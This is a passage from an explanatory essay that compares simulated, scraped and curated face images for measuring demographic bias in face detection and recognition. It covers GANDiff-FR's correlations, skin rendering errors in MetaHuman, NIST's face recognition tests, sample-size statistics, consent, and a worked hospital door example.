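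The study ranked models, not groups of people, which is probably easier. The models ranged from small networks trained only on generated faces to much stronger ones, while the groups in a demographic test may differ by only a point or two. A high rank correlation also means less when there are few items to rank. With four groups, swapping the two worst-served ones still gives ρ = 1 − 12/60 = 0.8, even though the wrong group is then ranked as the worst served.

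### GANDiff-FR and its correlation of 0.85

*GANDiff FR* makes the stronger claim that demographic gaps found in generated images also appear in photographs. The researchers generated 10,000 images, ten of each of 1,000 invented people, with 200 people in each of five groups. A GAN made the faces, and a diffusion model then changed the head angle (by up to 30 degrees), the direction of the light, or the expression, one at a time.

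They compared three face-matching methods at a threshold that let through one in 10,000 pairs of different people. Converted to false non-match rates, the results were:

| Method | White | Black | East Asian | South Asian | Hispanic | Largest gap | Gap stated in the paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArcFace | 1.8% | 4.9% | 3.3% | 6.2% | 5.5% | 4.4 points | 6.3 points |
| CosFace | 2.2% | 3.8% | 2.9% | 4.7% | 4.0% | 2.5 points | 3.8 points |
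| AdaFace | 1.5% | 2.2% | 1.9% | 2.8% | 2.5% | 1.3 points | 2.5 points |

The paper defines the gap as the difference between the best and worst groups, so the last two columns should match. They don't, and the paper doesn't explain why. AdaFace has the smallest gap in both columns.

The researchers then attributed 42% of the remaining gap to lighting, 31% to head angle and 27% to expression, the three things they had varied. They also reported that side lighting caused particular trouble for darker skin. The shares add up to 100%, which leaves nothing for face shape, mistakes by the generator or combinations such as side lighting on a turned head. The researchers don't explain how they estimated the shares. The shares also depend on the ranges tested, so head angle would probably count for more if heads turned by up to 90 degrees instead of 30. Lighting may well matter most on these images,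 but the 42% figure doesn't apply to face matching in general.

For the comparison with photographs, the researchers used three existing collections:

| Collection | Correlation | Difference between generated and real performance |
|---|---|---|
| BUPT | 0.92 | 2.8% |
| RFW | 0.89 | 3.2% |
| CASIA-WebFace | 0.85 | 4.1% |

The paper describes the middle column as the correlation between "disparity patterns" in generated and real images, but doesn't specify which numbers, or how many, make up a pattern. They could be error rates for each group, gaps between pairs of groups, or results for each combination of method and group.

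How strongly the 0.92 correlation counts as evidence depends heavily on how many points it was calculated from. According to *Massively Annotated Datasets for Assessment of Synthetic and Real Data* (2024), the BUPT collections have only four group labels (African, Asian, Caucasian and Indian), so the generated Hispanic faces have no counterpart there. If the correlation used one number per group, two unrelated sets of numbers would correlate at least that strongly, positively or negatively, about 8% of the time. If it used a number for each of the three methods in each group, there would be 12 points, and chance would be a less likely explanation. But those points would not be independent if all three methods had trouble with the same groups.

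A high correlation also doesn't show that the gaps are similar in size. Gaps of 1, 2 and 3 points on photographs would correlate perfectly with gaps of 10, 20 and 30 points on generated faces. The differences of 2.8% to 4.1% between performance on generated and real faces are larger than AdaFace's demographic gap, by either figure.

The evidence that the faces are realistic is weak too. One figure the paper cites, 98.2%, is how often a detection program correctly told real faces from generated ones, which suggests that the two were easy to distinguish. A second figure, 89%, measures how much human reviewers agreed with one another, but they could have agreed that a face looked fake.

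The gaps in *GANDiff FR* may resemble those on photographs, but the published correlations don't establish that they do. A table of each group's error rate on generated and real images, for each method, would let readers judge.

### How a simulator can treat groups differently

A simulator can create a false gap if it depicts some people less accurately than others. Kim, Rushmeier and colleagues (2021) argue in *Countering Racial Bias in Computer Graphics Research* that researchers built the standard methods for depicting skin and hair around people who looked like themselves, with pale skin and straight hair. Subsurface scattering, the effect that makes skin look slightly translucent, dominates the appearance of only young, white Europeans and fair-skinned East Asians, yet it has become almost synonymous with realistic skin.

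They found 19 graphics publications that offered only pictures of white people as evidence that a method could depict human skin. In at least four cases, the same bias had reached commercial software. Forty-one publications on hair showed only straight or wavy styles, and just two tried to depict the tightly curled hair of more than a billion people in Africa and its diaspora.

These counts show which people the researchers used to check their methods, but not how badly any program renders other people. In *True to Tone?*, Schneider, Menezes and colleagues (2026) measured this for skin colour in MetaHuman, a widely available system for making realistic characters. They estimated the skin colour of the person in each of 827 portraits in four ways. They then applied each colour to a single MetaHuman head, using each combination of two recolouring methods and three kinds of lighting, which produced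 19,848 images. Finally, they compared the individual typology angle of each rendered face with that of the person in the photograph.

The median error rose from 12 degrees for the lightest of six skin groups to 49 degrees for the darkest, and most of the dark faces came out too light. Lighting made a large difference for the two darkest groups:

| Lighting | Second-darkest group | Darkest group |
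|---|---|---|
| Copied from the photograph | 4° | 11° |
| Paramount (a studio portrait set-up) | 31° | 47° |
| Frontal studio lamp | 40° | 54° |

Part of the error under studio lamps comes from the comparison, because the researchers measured colours in finished pictures, where a brighter lamp makes the same skin look lighter. Even so, a tester who selects a dark skin and lights it with a strong frontal lamp may get pictures of medium-looking skin. A detector that fails on dark faces could then pass the test, so a faulty simulation can hide a real gap as well as create a false one.

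Scans of too few people can distort face-matching results in the same way as a generator with too little variety. If the scans used to build a morphable model include only a few dark-skinned people, the dark-skinned faces it produces may all resemble one another, which would inflate the false match rate for that group.

Learned generators produce some groups more often than others, and they also leave faint traces in their images that a classifier can learn to use. *From Fake to Real* (Qraitem, Saenko and Plummer, 2023) gives the example of a developer who adds generated pictures of smiling women to training photographs that include few of them. The network may then learn to expect women to smile only in generated images. Training on generated images first and photographs afterwards reduced the problem and raised accuracy for the worst-served group by up to 20% over earlier methods.

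This study was about training, but it matters for tests because developers increasingly train on generated images. A smile detector with such a shortcut might label every generated woman in a test "smiling", and the tester would find a gender gap that did not exist in photographs. Generated images also keep traces of the photographs their generator was trained on. Zeng, Yin and Liu (2024), in *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets*, trained a separate generator on each of three photo collections. A network could tell which generator had made an image 78% of the time, against 33% by guessing.

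### Measuring and correcting the faults

The best reply to these objections is that a tester can inspect a simulation and fix it. Schneider and colleagues reduced the median error for the darkest skins from 54 degrees to 11 by replacing the frontal lamp with lighting copied from the photograph. Across all three kinds of lighting, the error for this group fell from 57 degrees to 37 when they estimated skin colour with a program that separated it from the effect of the light. Feng and colleagues had built the program for their study of skin and lighting.

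Testers can also create a suspected fault on purpose. In the invented detector test, a tester who thinks the dark-skinned faces look too flat can flatten the light-skinned faces to the same degree and run the detector again. If the miss rate for lighter skin rises from 10% to nearly 30%, flatness probably causes most of the gap. If it stays at 10%, flatness alone doesn't explain the misses, although it might still matter in combination with dark skin.

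Measuring simulated faces reveals only the faults that someone has thought to check for. A face can have exactly the right colour and still lack the fine texture that a detector relies on. Colour measurements therefore can't replace a comparison with photographs, but a tester can use them to identify simulations that are not yet worth comparing.

### When a test finds no gap

A test may find no gap because there is none or because the images are unsuitable, in which case the tester learns little about real people. The test can't reveal a difference if it is so easy that the detector finds every face, as can happen with clean, bright, frontal renderings, or so hard that it misses nearly everyone. Rendering dark skin too light, or covering it with clothes, also makes the groups more alike than their labels suggest.

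Too few simulated people can also produce a misleading result, however many images there are. Suppose a detector's results on any two images of the same head have a correlation of 0.2, because some heads are easier to detect than others. For estimating the average error rate across people, m images of one head are then worth as much as

m / (1 + (m − 1) × 0.2)

images of different people. Ten images are worth 3.6, a hundred are worth 4.8, and ten thousand are worth just under 5. The extra images show more precisely how the detector treats that head in different scenes, but they reveal almost nothing more about other heads.

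The 2018 test of four commercial detectors used only one head, and the first CARLA study had one pedestrian figure for each skin tone. Such tests don't show what would happen with other people, whether or not they reveal a gap. The MetaHuman study also reports results for a single head, but its researchers tried others and saw the same trends.

The number of simulated people can still overstate the variety in a test if many of them look alike, as in ControlFace10k. If a generator makes 200 faces that are near-copies of 20, the test has closer to 20 people than 200.

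### What a careful test reports

A tester should set a minimum accuracy in advance and check that each group meets it on easy images, such as frontal faces in good light. Suppose a detector finds 98% of such faces in photographs, but in renderings it finds 97% of the light-skinned faces and only 80% of the dark-skinned ones. The overall accuracy might look acceptable, but the simulation is not ready for measuring a gap between these groups. The 80% may instead reflect a real weakness in the detector that the easy photographs did not reveal, so the tester should photograph some people in the same simple conditions before changing the software.

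Testers also need to collect realism ratings separately for each group, and the images should be matched. Ratings of unmatched characters are hard to interpret, as *Evaluating the Uncanny Valley Effect in Dark Colored Skin Virtual Humans* (Araujo, Costa and Musse, 2023) shows. In that study, 82 people rated 16 dark-skinned characters from films, games and other media. The average realism rating was 1.90 on a scale from 1 to 3, compared with 2.05 for white characters in an earlier study. The difference was statistically significant, but the characters and raters were different, and both sets of characters included cartoons, so adding one more cartoon to either set would have changed its average. A tester can avoid this problem by showing raters the same head in the same scenes with different skins. Raters should come from all the groups shown, but 82% of those in this study were White.

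The report should also include results on real photographs taken in similar conditions. Standard collections are often poor for this purpose. Karpukhin and colleagues found that between 63% and 88% of the pairs in five common face-matching benchmarks showed White people, so the error rates for other groups are based on far fewer pairs. Borsukiewicz and colleagues suggest that model rankings from a generated set should differ from rankings from photographs no more than rankings from different sets of photographs differ from one another. Testers could apply the same standard to demographic gaps by measuring the gap on two or more real collections and checking whether the simulated gap falls within the range of the real ones.

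In a test of face matching, people should also check that each pair of faces is labelled correctly. They did so for Liang and Balakrishnan, whose test used 555,000 human judgements in all.

Finally, the tester should calculate uncertainty over people instead of images. The face-detector design described earlier had 360 scenes for each skin shade, but only ten face shapes, with 36 scenes each. The detector missed 18 more of the darkest faces than of the lightest, a gap of 5 points. Suppose the extra misses were spread over the ten shapes like this:

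0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 4, 7

Treating all 360 scenes as independent gives a standard error of 1.1 points and a 95% interval of about 3 to 7 points. Calculating a separate gap for each of the ten face shapes, then the standard error of those gaps, gives 1.9 points and an interval of about 0.6 to 9.4 points. The test still suggests that darker skin causes more misses, but the effect could be very small or nearly twice the estimate. One face shape accounts for 7 of the 18 extra misses, and without it the gap falls to 3.4 points. Rendering another thousand scenes with the same ten shapes would narrow the interval only a little, while adding 30 new shapes would cut its width by more than half.

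## What does simulation gain and lose against scraped or curated photographs?

Photographs show real people, so a test on them has no synthetic-to-real gap. But the tester is limited to the people, poses and lighting in the photographs, and these depend on where the photographs came from. Researchers have mostly downloaded photographs from the web, recruited people to pose, or used official portraits such as visa photographs.

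### Photographs from the web

Scraping, or downloading pictures from the web in bulk, produces the largest sets. WebFace260M has 260 million photographs of 4 million people. Scraped pictures also show people in situations that a tester might never think to simulate. However, the web has far more pictures of some people than of others. *Identifying Bias in AI Using Simulation* and the later study by McDuff and colleagues report the make-up of three older sets:

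| Set | Who is in it |
|---|---|
| Labeled Faces in the Wild | 78% male, 85% White |
| IJB-A | Over 75% male; 7.8% of faces have Fitzpatrick type V or VI |
| MS-Celeb-1M | Over 75% men; almost half the people come from the United States, Canada, the United Kingdom and Germany |

In 2011 Antonio Torralba and Alexei Efros described several ways image collections become skewed. *Selection bias* arises when some kinds of image are more likely to enter a collection than others. *Capture bias* comes from how people take pictures. Photographers tend to point the camera at the front of a face, so even a huge set may contain few faces in profile. *Negative set bias* concerns the pictures that don't show the object of interest. If a face detector's test pictures without faces are all landscapes, the test won't show whether the detector mistakes statues for people.

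Software can add to the skew. Collectors often run a face detector over downloaded pictures to pick out those with faces, and *Identifying Bias in AI Using Simulation* names Labeled Faces in the Wild as a set affected by this step. It is a particular problem for anyone who wants to test another face detector, because the faces that detectors find hardest may already be missing. Suppose a collector uses an old detector to build a set, and a tester then uses the set to test a new one:

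| Invented data | Lighter skin | Darker skin |
|---|---|---|
| All faces on the web | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| New detector misses | 40 (4%) | 150 (15%) |
| Faces that the old detector found | 950 | 800 |
| New detector misses among these | 10 (1.1%) | 20 (2.5%) |

The true gap is 11 points, but the tester measures 1.4. The tester could avoid this error by having people search the pictures for faces. The error can't occur in a simulated test, because the software puts a face in every image whether or not any detector can find it.

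The labels on photographs can also be unreliable. Someone has to judge age, gender and skin tone from the picture, and even the names can be wrong. Borsukiewicz, Boutros and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Real Faces*, note that Labeled Faces in the Wild contains mislabelled images. If a dataset gives one person's photograph another person's name, the test counts an error when a face-matching system correctly tells the two people apart.

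### Photographs of recruited people

To build a *curated* set, such as Meta's Casual Conversations or Sony's FHIBE, researchers decide what they need, then recruit and pay people to provide it. Participants can state their own age and gender, and researchers who meet them can measure their skin colour with a meter, as Howard and colleagues did with 345 volunteers.

Balancing the numbers across demographic groups does not remove confounders. If participants take pictures at home, for instance, people in one country may have older phones or dimmer rooms than people in another.

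Researchers can prevent much of this by photographing everyone in the same room, with the same lamps and head angles. But the people they compare still differ in face shape and hair. Each participant also takes time and money, so these sets have far fewer people than the largest scraped ones.

### NIST's tests of face matching

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has access to far more official photographs than most researchers could collect. NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2019) used 18.27 million images of 8.49 million people to examine 189 algorithms. The images included mugshots and photographs from visa applications and border crossings. NIST does not release its test images, so developers can't train their systems on them.

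Companies submit new algorithms to NIST's ongoing tests throughout the year. To measure false matches, NIST compares good frontal portraits of two different people of the same sex, age group and region of birth. According to NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, each algorithm gets one threshold, set so that it wrongly matches 3 in 100,000 pairs overall. NIST then calculates a separate false match rate for each of 50 groups, formed from five regions, five age groups and two sexes.

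*Face Recognition*, a set of NIST slides (Grother, 2026), reports that most of the algorithms submitted since 2019 have false match rates that vary between groups. At the same threshold, one algorithm from March 2023 wrongly matched about 1 in 72 pairs of Nigerian women over 65 and 1 in 16,000 pairs of Polish men aged 20 to 35, a ratio of more than 200. *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* (Singal, 2026) reports that the gaps persisted in the results available in September 2026.

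NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) reports that leading algorithms are very accurate but generally produce more false matches for African and Asian faces, for women, and for the old and very young. There are exceptions, and some developers have reduced the gaps. Grother notes that some Chinese algorithms have low false match rates on Chinese faces, which suggests that the choice of training photographs matters.

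Small error rates can have large effects when a system searches a list of people. In one of Grother's examples, a casino compares 10,000 visitors a day with a list of 500 known cheats. If one in a million comparisons gives a false match, the casino will get about 10,000 × 500 / 1,000,000 = 5 false matches a day. If the rate were 60 times higher for one group, and all the visitors and known cheats belonged to that group, there would be about 300 a day.

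A factor of 60 is realistic for some algorithms. In its search tests, NIST uses a list of about 350,000 people and sets the threshold so that 0.2% of searches for East European women who are not on the list return a false match. With one algorithm, the rate for East Asian women was about 200 times higher, or roughly 40%. Part of this difference arose because the list contained 94,115 East Asian women and only 27,994 East European women, which gave the system more chances to make a mistake. NIST's approximate correction divides each rate by the number of people from that group on the list:

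200 × 27,994 / 94,115 ≈ 60

With another algorithm, no group's uncorrected rate was more than three times that of East European women. A buyer therefore needs results for the specific product, on a list similar to the one it will be used with.

### What NIST's photographs can and cannot show

NIST's results are strong evidence that the gaps affect real people, but weaker evidence of what causes them, because the tests are observational. NIST also uses country of birth as a rough substitute for ethnicity, which the records don't include. In its search tests, it tries to limit this problem by choosing countries with little recent migration from other continents.

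Demographic gaps in false matches appear even when the photographs are excellent, but false non-matches depend much more on how the photograph is taken. NIST's examples are dim light that underexposes dark skin and a camera not adjusted for very tall people, so that their heads appear tilted. Simulation works well for studying these causes because the tester can fix the camera's height and render the same person at 1.6 and 2 metres tall.

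Simulation makes false matches harder to study, because simulated people from a group with few scans or photographs may resemble one another more than real members of that group do.

Real photographs also record changes, such as aging, that are hard to imitate. Grother reports that in one of NIST's tests, a 2024 algorithm from Clearview AI searched a gallery of 1.6 million for people who had first been photographed ten years earlier. It failed to find 15.5% of the women and 22.3% of the men who were young teenagers in the first picture. A face model could make a 13-year-old look 23, but the result would depend on the model's assumptions about how faces age.

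Critics have objected that NIST's images are too good to represent actual use. NIST replies that large gaps in false match rates appear even with good images. It acknowledges that poor quality could make the gaps larger or smaller, depending on the algorithm. A gap measured on visa portraits therefore doesn't show how large the gap will be on street-camera images.

How to summarise 50 error rates is also open to dispute. One of NIST's measures divides the highest rate by the *geometric mean*, which for four rates is the fourth root of their product:

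| Invented false match rates for four groups | Highest rate / geometric mean |
|---|---|
| 0.01%, 0.01%, 0.01%, 0.08% | 4.8 |
| 0.01%, 0.01%, 0.08%, 0.08% | 2.8 |

The second system treats two groups badly instead of one, yet it gets the better score. *Certifying fairness in face recognition* (Sanon, 2026) reports research by the testing company Fime and academic partners that found no single measure reliable enough to assess demographic bias. This also applies to simulated tests, so they should report the rate for each group.

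### Rare combinations

Even a large set of photographs may contain few examples of the conditions that matter. Suppose that a demographic group makes up 5% of a set and that 2% of all photographs show a head in profile. If group and pose are independent, the expected number of profile pictures of that group in 10,000 photographs is

10,000 × 0.05 × 0.02 = 10

The actual number would usually be between 4 and 17. If photographers took profile pictures of this group less often than of others, there would be fewer. If the tester also needed dim light, which occurs in one picture in ten, the expected number would be one.

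Ten pictures say little about an error rate. If a detector misses 2 of the 10, the measured rate is 20%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 51%. Narrowing this range takes a very large set:

| Photographs in the set | Pictures of the combination | Misses | 95% interval for the miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 | 2 | 6% to 51% |
| 100,000 | 100 | 20 | 13% to 29% |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 200 | 18% to 23% |

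These intervals assume that every picture shows a different person. They would be wider if the same people appeared repeatedly.

Balancing the groups solves only part of the problem. Even if the group made up half of 10,000 photographs instead of 5%, only 100 would show its members in profile. A curated set can include more profile pictures because the photographer can ask everyone to turn sideways.

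At the price Wood and colleagues paid for rendering, 1,000 simulated images of this combination would cost about $72, not counting the work of building the 3D models. The tester could also render the same 1,000 scenes with lighter skin, which scraping can't provide.

However, the extra images do not add people. If the tester renders 20 heads in 50 scenes each, with the correlation of 0.2 used earlier, the 50 images of each head give only as much information as 4.6 images of different people. The whole set of 1,000 gives as much as about 93, so the uncertainty is close to that in the middle row of the table, before allowing for any faults in the rendering.

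The 2% figure for profile pictures came from the photographs. It may be wrong for the place where a company plans to use the detector, and a simulation can't correct it.

### The three sources compared

| | Scraped photographs | Curated photographs | Simulated images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Only over which pictures to keep | Pose, lighting and camera, but not a person's skin or face shape | Nearly complete with rendering, partial with learned generators |
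| Rare combinations | Few, unless the set is huge | As many as participants will pose for | As many as the tester wants |
| Realism | Real people in everyday settings | Real people, often posing | Faults that may affect some groups more than others |
| Number of real people | Thousands to millions | Usually hundreds or thousands | None in the images; often hundreds or thousands in the scans or photographs behind them |
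| Labels | Guesses from pictures, and sometimes wrong names | Mostly from the participants | From the scene or the prompt; perceived gender and age need human raters |
| Cost | Low to download, high to label well | High for each person | High to set up, low for each extra image |
| Consent | Usually none | For stated uses | Depends on the scans or photographs behind the images |
| Repeatability | Good until the owner withdraws the set | Good while the set and participants' permission remain | Exact if the software, 3D parts and settings remain available |

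The last row is less favourable to simulation in practice than it looks. Nine of the 25 simulated face sets that Borsukiewicz and colleagues found were not public. Outsiders can't repeat a test that used a private set unless the researchers release enough code and data to recreate the images. But if researchers publish the images, developers may train on them, and a system could then pass the test without improving on new faces. NIST avoids this by keeping its photographs private, but outsiders then have to trust its checks.

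### Consent and law

People in scraped photo sets rarely know that researchers are using their faces. Borsukiewicz and colleagues argue that this conflicts with privacy laws such as the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation and Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act, which protect facial data as a biometric identifier.

Of 16 sets of real faces that Borsukiewicz and colleagues list, ten were no longer available from their original authors in 2025, three had always been private, and only three were still available. One of the available sets, MS1MV2, is a cleaned-up version of MS-Celeb-1M, which was among the ten. Copies of withdrawn sets still circulate online, but two leading computer vision conferences, CVPR and ICCV, now caution researchers against using them. A tester who wants to repeat an old result must therefore either use a withdrawn set or accept that the comparison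 won't be exact.

Simulated people can't be harmed by a loss of privacy, but their images usually come from data about real people. McDuff and colleagues, for example, trained their generator on MS-Celeb-1M, and deleting a person's photograph from that dataset would not remove what the generator had already learned from it. Withdrawal is simpler with a curated set, because its owner can delete the participant's pictures.

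Rendered faces often depend on 3D scans, which usually require a person's cooperation, so researchers can ask permission. But someone who agrees to be scanned for film characters has not necessarily agreed to help test police software.

Borsukiewicz and colleagues say simulated faces can be made ethically either without using any real faces or by using only those of people who have consented. They consider the second more practical at present. They also say that a simulated face should not be recognisable as a person from the training photographs. A tester can use a face-matching system to compare each simulated face with the training set, and discard any that is too similar to a real one.

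### The charge of diversity-washing

Another objection is that simulated people can make a test look more inclusive than it is, which some critics call *diversity-washing*. McDuff and colleagues' generator, for example, learned from photographs of only 96 South Asian women, all of them celebrities. A company could use a generator like this to make 10,000 faces and announce that it had tested its product on 10,000 South Asian women, even though no South Asian woman had taken part in the test and the looks of the same 96 women had influenced every image.

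A defender of simulation could reply that testing with photographs is often worse. A company with ten photographs of people with a rare combination of traits may miss a serious fault that 1,000 simulated images would reveal. Simulation also means that people from small groups don't have to provide thousands of photographs each time a company updates its product.

This reply justifies using simulation to look for faults, because a company can check any fault it finds on real people, but it doesn't justify using simulated faces alone to support a public claim that a product is fair. A company that publishes results from simulated faces should at least state how many real people from each group its scans or training photographs include, and whether those people agreed to this use.

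### A combined test of one face detector

A tester can combine the strengths of simulation and photography. Suppose a hospital wants to install a camera that opens a staff door when it detects a face. The tester could work in three stages.

The tester first uses simulation to find conditions in which the face detector may be biased. They render 40 different heads, each with lighter and darker skin, in a wide range of lighting and poses. In most conditions, the detector misses about 2% of faces regardless of skin tone. In dim light with the head turned, it misses 8% of the lighter-skinned faces and 30% of the darker-skinned ones. The tester confirms these figures on a new set of scenes, since the first set may have exaggerated them.

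**2. Confirm them with photographs.** The tester recruits and pays volunteers, explains how the hospital will use the pictures, and photographs them at the actual door with the actual camera. Each person poses in bright and dim light, facing the camera and turned away. About 50 people per group would give an 80% chance of detecting a gap between 8% and 30%. But the simulation may have overstated the gap, and detecting a difference between 8% and 20% would take about 130 per group. The tester therefore recruits 150 for each:

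| Invented data, dim light and head turned | Simulation | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Lighter skin, faces missed | 8% | 12 of 150 (8%) |
| Darker skin, faces missed | 30% | 27 of 150 (18%) |
| Gap | 22 points | 10 points |

The problem also appears in the photographs, but the gap is less than half as large as in the simulation, with a 95% interval of about 2 to 18 points. In the other conditions, the detector again misses about 2% of each group.

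The simulation made this practical by showing the tester which pictures to take. If the group appeared in 5% of scraped photographs, the pose in 2% and dim light in 10%, the tester would have needed about 1.5 million photographs to find 150 that combined all three.

**3. To estimate the effect in use,** the tester needs to know how often staff approach the door in dim light with their heads turned. The detector's log records only the faces that the detector found, so reviewers watch a sample of video from the door, with the staff's permission, and count everyone who approaches. Staff report their own skin tone, since reviewers could easily misjudge it in dim footage.

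If 4% of approaches in both groups happen under these conditions, the overall miss rates are

lighter skin: 0.04 × 8% + 0.96 × 2% = 2.2%

darker skin: 0.04 × 18% + 0.96 × 2% = 2.6%

The 10-point gap shrinks to 0.4 points because the conditions are uncommon. But suppose darker-skinned staff work more night shifts, so that the figure for them is 12%:

darker skin: 0.12 × 18% + 0.88 × 2% = 3.9%

If darker-skinned staff use the door 500 times a day, the detector will miss them about 20 times, compared with about 11 times at the rate for lighter-skinned staff. A brighter lamp might remove most of the difference, and the tester can try several lamps in the simulation before the hospital buys one.

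Reviewers can also use the video to check the first two stages. If they find that the detector misses 6% of darker-skinned staff instead of the predicted 3.9%, and the difference is too large to be due to chance, some other condition is probably causing errors. The footage might show, for example, that many of the missed people were wearing surgical masks, which the tester did not simulate.
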